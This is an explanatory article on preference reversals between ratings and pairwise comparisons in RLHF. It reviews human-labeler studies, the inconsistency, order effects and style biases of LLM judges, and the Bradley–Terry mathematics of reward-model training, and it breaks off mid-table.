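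The researchers checked answer length, though not specifically for the contradicted pairs. Winning and losing answers in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and people's ratings didn't rise steadily with length. This makes a strong overall preference for longer answers unlikely in either ratings or comparisons. But the answers were all fairly short, because the researchers capped them at 128 tokens, or around 100 words.

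They also asked a separate set of workers to explain their judgments on 50 instructions. According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. This would fit the prominence effect if labelers consider accuracy most important. But two of the three contradictions that the paper prints in full show the opposite pattern.

In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named two people once each. Both answers failed the task. The first was short, and the second told a rambling story about sharing an orange. Two of the three workers who compared them chose the story, and one called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison." The workers who rated the answers separately gave the short one a 4 and the story a 2, mostly because the story broke so many of the rules.

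In another, the task was to explain what the *Age of Empires* video games are, using a supplied passage. All three workers who compared the answers chose the more detailed one. Those who rated that answer gave it a 4, while the other answer got a 5. Two of them complained that the detailed answer merely copied the passage or didn't interpret it.

The third example fits the abstract better. Two workers chose one question because the other broke an instruction, which the raters hadn't noticed when they gave that question a 7.

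The first two examples fit the idea that extra detail stands out more next to another answer. A worker who sees one answer can only check it against the instructions, and so might pay more attention to the rules. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) likewise reports that comparisons amplify minor differences in tone or style for newer model judges. Three hand-picked examples can't establish which way the effect runs in people, but they suggest features that a larger study could sort by.

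### Effects on a trained model

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affected which answers a reward model selects. They had too few human labels for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest.

Workers judged these best-of-64 answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings. A tie counted as half a win. When workers made comparisons, the base model, which gave a random one of its 64 answers, won 33.9% of the time. These are the gains over the base model, in percentage points:

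| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The paper concludes that a reward model does better when it is judged in the same format it was trained on. The second row hardly supports this, because its gap of 0.7 points amounts to about four wins over 553 instructions. The standard error of a single win rate could be as high as 2.1 points, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The 5.9-point gap in the first row is more convincing because it is roughly twice the standard error of a difference between two independent win rates.

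The human results therefore support the more modest claim that training on comparisons had a clear advantage when people made comparisons and none when they gave ratings. That would still matter, because a developer who tested the models only with comparisons would conclude that comparison data produced twice the improvement, while one who used ratings would see little reason to prefer either kind of training data.

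The crossover is clearer when GPT-3.5 does the judging. In a second experiment, the researchers based their reward models on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model:

| How GPT-3.5 judged the answers | Trained on ratings | Ratings converted to pairs | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 43.9% | 45% | 47.3% |
| Ratings | 47.7% | 46% | 42.0% |

These are win rates against DaVinci-003. For the middle column, the researchers turned the ratings into winners and losers and trained on them as they did on the comparisons. The crossover remained, so the difference in training method can't fully explain it. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have done well by learning GPT-3.5's habits in one format, whether or not those habits reflect what people want. Human judges provide a more independent test, but the crossover in their results is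 too small to be sure of.

### When the same labelers do both tasks

Testing for reversals requires ratings and comparisons from the same labeler, but few public datasets link the two. *Whose Gold?* notes that datasets preserving individual judgments from several labelers are scarce, and that HelpSteer2, a popular ratings dataset, contains only combined scores with no labeler identities. In some later studies, the same people did both tasks, but none of these studies was designed to find preference reversals.

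*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published comparisons collected alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. Labelers saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, labelers still consistently preferred one answer. This supports treating tied ratings as missing detail rather than as contradicting the comparisons.

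The study's design partly explains the high correlation. Labelers could see both answers while rating them and stated a preference just after giving the scores, which made it easy to be consistent. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. The result shows that ratings and comparisons can agree when labelers make them together, but ratings of single answers, collected separately, might match comparisons much less closely.

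Bansal and colleagues collected a third set of judgments, in which labelers saw both answers but still rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as comparisons did. Since the scale was the same, this suggests that seeing the other answer matters a good deal. But Bansal and colleagues don't report how many of these disagreements were ties, or how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

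A study of translation shows one way that judging answers separately can go wrong. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The number and severity of the errors determined a translation's score.

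When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently in 27% of cases if they judged the translations separately and 67% if they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. A translation judged alone can therefore lose points for an error that goes unmarked in the other, which could reverse their order even if the translator's standards stay the same. Song and colleagues found the least agreement between separate scoring and simple choices, and attribute this largely to ties.

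Zhao and colleagues came closer to the linked, repeated design needed to test for reversals. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting were split into three groups of five, and each group rated 50 paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. At least two days later, they compared pairs of the same paintings. While rating, the specialists could consult example paintings for each score, which should have made the scale easier to use. When they saw a pair again, they gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the person.

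Ratings were still noisier. After the researchers converted the ratings into winners and ties, all five specialists in a group agreed on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. These figures measure agreement between specialists. Checking each specialist's ratings against their own comparisons, with the repeated pairs as a baseline, would test for reversals much better than the 2023 study did. The researchers plan to release the individual judgments, so someone could run this test, though it would use paintings rather than chatbot answers, and the specialists always gave ratings before making comparisons.

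### How stable a single rating is

Another possibility is that labelers often have no settled preference for either format to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort labelers' responses into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion.
- A constructed preference is a judgment the person forms on the spot, based on whatever stands out.
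- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a labeler who misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person actually values, although it may not be fully formed.

The tests of human labelers used two existing datasets that contain only ratings, so they measure whether ratings are stable but can't show whether ratings contradict comparisons.

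The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

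These numbers don't show how common each kind is among all ratings, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The paper also gives very different estimates of how often people are inconsistent. In its main table, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) are inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity cutoff, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) are. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a rating a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reason to have a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar small talk ended up in that category. Some people may have had a reason that the exchange alone doesn't reveal. For example, a polite reply to "thank you" might deserve a lower score if the advice before it was bad.

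In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they thought differed only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

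Comparing the average ratings within each pair helps separate instability from a consistent effect of wording. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording seems to have pushed people in one direction. For a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, yet the averages were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. Collecting more labels would average out this instability, but it would not remove a consistent effect of wording, or of a format that consistently favored one type of answer.

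People may not notice when their judgments are unstable. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that participants failed to detect 91% of the times the experimenter secretly swapped their choice.

### Filtering out inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing the less consistent labelers changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of consistency for this test doesn't involve repeated questions. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated:

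inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

A person who gives every self-harm prompt a score between 80 and 90, but whose other ratings cover the whole scale, will have a low ratio for that theme, which could mean that their view of self-harm is stable. But someone who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones will have a higher ratio, even if they would give the same scores a week later. The filter may therefore remove some labelers who make finer distinctions along with the careless ones.

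Excluding the less consistent labelers also removes people who tend to see less harm. Labelers with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, so keeping only them was bound to push some prompts above the cutoff for harm. The researchers set that cutoff at a score of 50 and simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent labelers reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent ones reversed it on 11. Panels drawn from a random half of the labelers might also have reversed some verdicts, but the researchers didn't include that comparison.

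The flipped labels show that a safety dataset can depend heavily on whose ratings its developers keep. The discarded ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

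## Testing model judges with scores and comparisons

Model judges are easier to test for preference reversals than people, because the same judge can score and compare thousands of answers. Several studies have found that a judge's scores and comparisons often disagree. Much of this disagreement comes from ties, randomness and the order of the answers. But some judges also give features such as a confident tone more weight when comparing answers than when scoring them, which is closer to what psychologists found with gambles.

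### How a judge scores and compares

To get a score, a developer sends the judge a prompt containing the user's question, one answer and instructions. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) told judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short explanation, and finish with a number from 1 to 5. For a pairwise verdict, the judge considered the same qualities in two answers and finished with a letter that meant the first was better, the second was better or they tied.

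The pairwise prompt also included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. Order often affects a judge's choice anyway, so careful developers run each comparison in both orders. They usually record a tie if the winner changes, as Bansal and colleagues did.

A developer who can see the judge's probabilities can add them across the two orders instead. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, so the usual method records a tie. Adding the probabilities gives A 1.35 and B 0.65, so A wins. Both methods stop an answer from benefiting from its position, but recording a tie discards a fairly clear preference.

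### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

*TrustJudge* describes the main problem as lower-rated answers beating higher-rated ones, but its formal definition is as broad as Bansal and colleagues', so a tie in one format and a winner in the other also counts as inconsistent.

Wang and colleagues measured this on about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two standard benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They also tested a remedy in which they asked the judge for a score on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely score.

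| Judge | Inconsistent with five-point scores | Inconsistent with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

By the same definition, GPT-3.5 was inconsistent on 58% of pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study. But *TrustJudge* deliberately mixed answers from strong and weak models, which probably made many of the pairs easier to judge.

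Wang and colleagues blame most of the inconsistency on coarse scores. In one of their examples, the judge gave an answer a 62% chance of deserving a 3 and a 38% chance of deserving a 4. Taking the most likely score gives this answer a 3, the same as an answer the judge is certain deserves a 3. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, preserves the difference by giving the first answer 3.38 and the second 3.

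Independent evidence shows that tied scores hide usable preferences. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, but in 72% of those ties, the average of its score distribution favored the answer that people preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and its averages favored the preferred answer in 69% of them.

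Still, coarse scores explain only part of the inconsistency in *TrustJudge*. The remedy removed just over a third of it for Llama-3.1-70B and about a fifth for the other three judges. The rest isn't necessarily strict contradiction. Two averaged scores are rarely identical, so almost any tie in the comparison now counts as a conflict. Wang and colleagues recommend treating very small score differences as ties, which helps, but they don't report how often a judge picked different winners in the two formats.

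Agreement between the formats also doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4o's averaged scores were closer than its ordinary scores to human-verified reference scores only 50.3% of the time on the five-point scale and 55.6% on the 100-point scale. The improvement with reasoning in the gambling experiment may not carry over to every judge of written answers, either. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

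### Unstable verdicts on close pairs

A judge that has to choose between two equally good answers may not pick the same one every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times, in random order, for each of 29 questions. The judges also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

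On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The rate was above 20% for 28% of questions, while on many others the verdict almost never changed. The rate reached 56% on one question, which is possible only because the judge could also call a tie. These rates include order effects as well as randomness, since a judge that always picked the first answer would change its verdict whenever the order changed.

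The scores barely differed, with an average gap between the two answers of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can create a false impression of a difference in quality. That may be true for some questions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Yagubyan tested whether one set of answers scored higher across all 29 questions, so advantages in opposite directions could cancel out. Scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points between trials. With 50 scores per answer, this variation would produce an average gap of only about 0.1 points if the answers were equally good. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, so the scores probably reflect small differences between the answers on some questions.

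Collecting just one score per answer would miss those differences. Yagubyan estimates that a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 may be noise. Single comparisons are also unreliable. On average, it took 11 of them for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely output, cut the rate of changed verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But at that setting, a judge that only slightly favors one answer will pick it nearly every time, so its verdicts will look more certain than they are.

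This instability is easy to miss in overall results. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran the standard Arena-Hard judge with the same settings. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point.

### Whether close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers worry too much about this kind of inconsistency. If the scores of two answers differ by Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives:

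P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If Δ is 0.2, the judge should pick A about 55% of the time, so two independent verdicts will disagree almost half the time. If Δ is 3, it should pick A about 95% of the time, and two verdicts will disagree only 9% of the time. The model predicts inconsistency on the first pair, so we learn little about the judge from it. A wrong verdict on the second pair is stronger evidence of a real problem and distorts a ranking of all the answers more.

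Brocai and Becker tested six small judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. They ran every comparison in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B did so for only 9% and 46%, but its overall ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of the much more consistent GPT-5.4-nano.

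Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the ranking. For the closest pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance. There were only 12 data points, and all the texts came from schools. There were almost no true cycles. Most violations of transitivity were cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to notice, but together they are large enough to notice.

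This is a good reason not to reject a judge for its overall inconsistency rate, but a good overall ranking is not enough for reward modeling. In best-of-n selection, the top few answers are often close in quality, and the reward model has to choose among them. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as judges improve.

Errors on close pairs also need to be random to average out. A judge that picks the longer answer when two answers are close in quality would still rank very good answers above very bad ones. But a reward model trained on its choices could learn to reward length, and a language model trained against that reward model could learn to write longer answers.

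### Features that sway comparisons

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) is the most direct test of whether features like this matter more in comparisons than in scores. Tripathi and colleagues used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as judges. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content, and asked the judge again.

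The rewriting changed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the preferences implied by scores. All three styles had similar effects. Some of the changes may have come from other effects of the rewriting, but those effects should have changed the scores too.

In a second experiment, the answers had to follow three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. A program checked that they did, so two answers could be equally good by the only standard the judge was supposed to apply. The judges gave the original and rewritten answers equal scores 85 to 93% of the time, but called them tied in only 2 to 7% of comparisons.

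Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scores are more robust. These results alone don't justify that, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would get a perfect result on both tests, yet its scores would be useless because they wouldn't change with the quality of the answers.

The researchers checked this by writing answers that broke one, two or all three instructions. In both formats, the judges generally favored the answer that followed the instructions, especially when the other broke several. The researchers then made the worse answers sound assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the scores barely changed. So the scores' stability wasn't merely a result of the judges ignoring quality.

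That supports the conclusion for rules that a judge can check in a single answer. It doesn't show that scores would reflect a subtle mistake or a missing argument, which may be hard to notice without a second answer. In some studies, scores are too insensitive. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports that many models gave every response the same score, so all of their pairs tied. A finer scale doesn't always help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 and still tied on 67% of pairs.

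*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between scores and comparisons in judges that listen to speech. The study used 149 pairs of recordings that expressed the same meaning in the same voice, one concisely and one in richer wording. When comparing the recordings, five judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the richer version 71% of the time on average, with ties counted as half, but their scores showed no consistent advantage for richer wording. Human listeners preferred the richer version 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance.

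Adding silence to the concise version didn't help it win, so the judges weren't simply rewarding longer recordings. They also tended to choose the louder version when the researchers changed only a recording's volume. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave both versions the same score but preferred the louder one when comparing them. People preferred louder recordings too, so comparisons by human labelers wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem.

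### Order effects

Judges can also favor an answer because of where it appears. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage reached 25 points for one system. Anand also audited published papers that compared systems using model judges and found that only 15.9% controlled for order.

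If a judge changes its verdict when the answers trade places, randomness could be the reason. Suppose the judge independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order. The chance that its two verdicts differ is:

2p(1−p)

If a judge's verdicts vary only at random, swapping the order of the responses will change at most 50% of them on average, so a higher rate is evidence that order matters. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a Gemma judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. A judge that ignored content and favored one position 88% of the time would produce about that rate. A rate below 50% is harder to interpret, because either randomness or a milder order effect could produce it.

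Letting a judge declare a tie doesn't reliably stop its verdicts from changing when the order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-5-mini picked a different winner after a swap in 42 to 46% of pairs when it had to choose one. With a tie option, this fell to 31 to 37%. But the judge also called many pairs tied in only one of the two orders, so its verdicts differed in 57 to 59% of pairs overall. The option made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3.1, which picked a different winner in about 32% of pairs with or without it.

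Some newer judges appear unaffected by answer order on one task but are sensitive to it on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the first answer almost exactly half the time. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare two versions of a machine learning experiment, one with a deliberate flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the most sensitive to order. It was right in 66% of individual comparisons but right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, which means it changed its verdict on about 46% of pairs. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary pairs.

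Guessing alone doesn't explain these changes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. In one example from the study, a model noticed in both orders that a proposal excluded certain failures, but it criticized the exclusion the first time and praised it after the proposals were swapped.

### Which disagreements are reversals

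A preference reversal in the original sense requires a different winner in each format, so choosing between two answers with tied scores doesn't count. Random choices between close answers will sometimes contradict the scores, but these contradictions should mostly disappear with repetition. Order effects violate procedure invariance, because swapping two answers shouldn't change which one is better. But the inconsistency is between two comparisons, and averaging over both orders stops it from favoring either answer.

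If a feature counts for more in comparisons than in scores, the contradiction should persist when the judgments are repeated and when the answers are swapped. The assertive answers that broke formatting rules are the best examples. If scores favored the answer that follows the rules in 90% of pairs and comparisons favored it in only 60%, then in at least 30% of pairs the judge must have scored the answers correctly but failed to choose the better one. Since these judges rarely called ties, most of those failures would be strict contradictions. Noisier comparisons could produce the same gap, but they wouldn't explain why comparisons became less accurate when the worse answer sounded more confident.

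A better explanation than scale compatibility is that putting two answers side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, whether a confident tone or a mistake. Tone and scores have no units in common, which makes scale compatibility an unlikely cause.

### Scores and comparisons from newer judges

The judges in *TrustJudge* and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* date mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the two in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were small models from 2024 and 2025. *Tampered ML* is more informative about recent models because it included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the best of them were sensitive to the order of the proposals. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound proposal in both orders for 77.9% of pairs, and its verdict depended on the order for between 16 and 20% of pairs.

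Ebadian and colleagues also had models score 1,000 of the pairs. Each model saw one proposal at a time and rated its soundness from 0 to 100, three times per proposal. A model got full credit for a pair if the sound proposal had the higher average score, and half credit for a tie. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when scoring proposals than when comparing them. Claude Opus 5 again did best, but reached only 68.8%.

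This is the opposite of what happened with assertive answers, and the materials may explain why. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed only 2% of the text. Because the two versions differ mainly in the flaw, a model that sees both can find it by comparing them, while a model that sees only one has to notice it unaided. Developers shouldn't expect comparisons to have as large an advantage when two answers differ in many ways.

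Comparisons aren't always better, either. In the study of replies to hate speech, the format made no significant overall difference to how well judges agreed with people. When Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its coherence scores, they agreed with people better than its comparisons did.

*Tampered ML* doesn't establish how often recent models reverse their preferences. Success on a pair in one format correlated only weakly with success in the other (0.17 to 0.26). But the best models favored the sound proposal more often than not in both formats, so noisier scores could account for much of the gap. One could count the strict contradictions, where a model chose one proposal in both orders but gave the other a higher average score, and then repeat the comparisons and scores for those pairs to see which contradictions persist.

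## Training on pairwise comparisons

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons learns how labelers rank two answers they see side by side. If the same labelers would put some of those answers in the opposite order when rating each one separately, neither the comparisons nor the checks that developers usually run on a reward model would show it.

### From choices to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a labeler prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. The reward model scores both answers in a comparison, and the loss measures how improbable those scores made the labeler's actual choice:

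loss = −log P(winner over loser)

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.05 if the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 if the loser leads by 3. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which raises winners' scores relative to losers'. Each comparison's effect is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so comparisons the model already predicts correctly and confidently have little effect.

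Suppose labelers choose A over B 77% of the time. Each choice of A raises A's score relative to B's, and each choice of B lowers it. These changes balance when the model also gives A a 77% chance of being chosen. A's score then exceeds B's by the log odds, log(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2.

Real datasets rarely contain the same pair of answers more than once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a given answer typically appears in only one comparison. A reward model therefore has to learn which features winning answers tend to share, which also lets it score answers that no labeler has seen.

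### An illustrative pair of answers

An example with invented numbers shows how a reversal affects training. Answer A is more accurate, and answer B is more detailed. The labeler gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and detail a weight of 0.3 when comparing the answers, but weights the two qualities equally when rating each answer separately.

| | Accuracy | Detail | Value in comparison | Value in separate rating |
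|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Answer B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7 |

A is ahead in the comparison and B in the ratings, as the prominence effect predicts if the labeler considers accuracy most important. A smaller change in weights would also reverse the order, as long as the weight on accuracy is above 0.625 in the comparison and below 0.625 in the ratings.

The labeler isn't perfectly consistent, so A won't win every comparison. Assume that the labeler's choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 2, which means that A's lead of 0.6 counts double:

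P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × 0.6)) = 77%

The reward model has no separate slope, so it learns a gap of 1.2 instead of 0.6. If it is trained on the labeler's choices across many different pairs and can detect accuracy and detail, it will learn to give 1.4 points per unit of accuracy and 0.6 per unit of detail, which are the comparison weights multiplied by the slope. These values produce the same gap of 1.2, since A gains 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 points for accuracy and loses 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 for detail.

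More data makes the estimated gap between A and B more precise. The margin of error falls from about 0.46 with 100 independent comparisons to about 0.05 with 10,000. But additional comparisons only improve the estimate of the weights that the labeler uses when comparing, and no number of them will reveal that B gets higher ratings than A.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the choice probabilities in the dataset, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores can match those probabilities exactly, training with enough data will find it.

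### When the size of the gap matters

The learned gap of 1.2 depends on the logistic curve. Sun and colleagues explain that this curve assumes each answer has a fixed value, a labeler judges both values with some error, and the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the same choices imply the same better answer but a different gap. If A wins 77% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, the second gap is 3.8 times as large as the first under the logistic curve, but only a little over 3 times as large under the normal curve.

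The slope creates another ambiguity. A gap of 1.2 could mean that A is slightly better and the labeler is fairly consistent, or that A is much better and the labeler is careless. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that developers don't always need to know the curve in advance. If labelers compare enough different answers, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Under some further conditions, this determines the relative sizes of the gaps, but still not their unit.

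For many uses, a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, as Sun and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2025). In best-of-n selection, for example, stretching or squeezing the scores makes no difference as long as the same answer still scores highest. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order consistent if it puts every pair of answers in the same order as their true values.

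The proof assumes that labelers choose the better answer at least half the time, and more often as the difference in value grows. If a model then agrees with nearly all of the labels, it will also order most pairs correctly. This guarantee requires too much agreement to be of much practical use. In one case, a model would have to match 99.75% of the labels, and even then the guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs would be at most 75%. Real labels are too noisy for any model to match that many.

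Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that, with unlimited data covering every pair, the standard loss and several others recover the right order if labelers choose the better answer more than half the time on each pair. They also show that training a language model on correctly ordered scores will improve its answers on average, although not necessarily by as much as possible.

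Both proofs rule out a preference reversal by assuming that the majority choice is the better answer, so neither theorem can settle whether to trust comparisons or ratings when they disagree. In the example, A wins 77% of comparisons. The assumption holds for this pair, and the reward model orders it correctly, if the developer cares about what labelers prefer in comparisons, but not if the ratings reflect what the developer cares about.

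Sun and colleagues also used more than 12,000 training runs to test whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry structure. They used an existing reward model to label the data and added errors that were more common on close pairs. They compared Bradley–Terry models with simple classifiers that predict whether an answer will win without looking at its opponent. In best-of-500 selection, the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when more were wrong. This supports the claim that exact gaps aren't essential for selection. But every label came from a single underlying score, so the runs couldn't include a reversal.

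The size of the gap matters more when developers use the scores to train a language model. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), in the ideal case training multiplies the odds of the model writing A instead of B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds by 3.3 if λ is 1 and by 11 if λ is 0.5. Wrong gaps can also hurt in practice. In simulated control tasks, *Sign-SZPO* (2025) found that most of the algorithms that assumed a logistic curve did noticeably worse when the choices followed a straight line.

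### Random errors and systematic reversals

Suppose a fifth of the labels get flipped at random, perhaps because labelers click the wrong button. If p is the original chance that A wins and ε is the share of flipped labels, the new chance is:

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flipping 20% of the labels lowers A's share of wins from 77% to 66% and the learned gap from 1.2 to 0.67. A stays ahead unless at least half the labels are flipped. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor of 1 − 2ε for a method that trains directly on comparisons, and notes that the signal weakens relative to the noise because the labels remain just as variable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that real disagreement between labelers also shrinks the gap, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

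A systematic reversal can change the sign of the gap. If the labeler used the rating weights to choose between A and B, with the same slope of 2, they would choose B 88% of the time and the gap would be −2, and this could happen without any labeling mistakes.

A dataset can also mix labels from different processes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that labelers' judgments shift under stress, but their calculation works for any systematic shift. If a share f of the labels come from a process that changes A's chance of winning by δ, A's overall chance changes by f × δ, no matter how many labels there are. In the example, δ is −65 percentage points, and the learned order flips once more than about 41% of the labels use the rating weights.

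Below that level, a systematic shift can look like random error. If 20% of the labels use the rating weights, the gap falls to 0.57, close to the 0.67 that random flips produce. Pairs without a tradeoff show the difference, because random errors weaken every preference, while a change of weights mostly affects pairs with a tradeoff. For two equally detailed answers with accuracies of 8 and 5, comparisons give a gap of 4.2. Random flips on 20% of the labels reduce it to 1.3, but using the rating weights for 20% reduces it only to 3.8, because the more accurate answer is better under both sets of weights.

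### Why held-out accuracy misses both

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training, counting how often the winner gets the higher score. This measure ignores the size of the gap. For the pair in the example, it gives:

| Training labels | Learned gap | Accuracy on new labels of the same kind | Accuracy on the original comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 1.2 | 77% | 77% |
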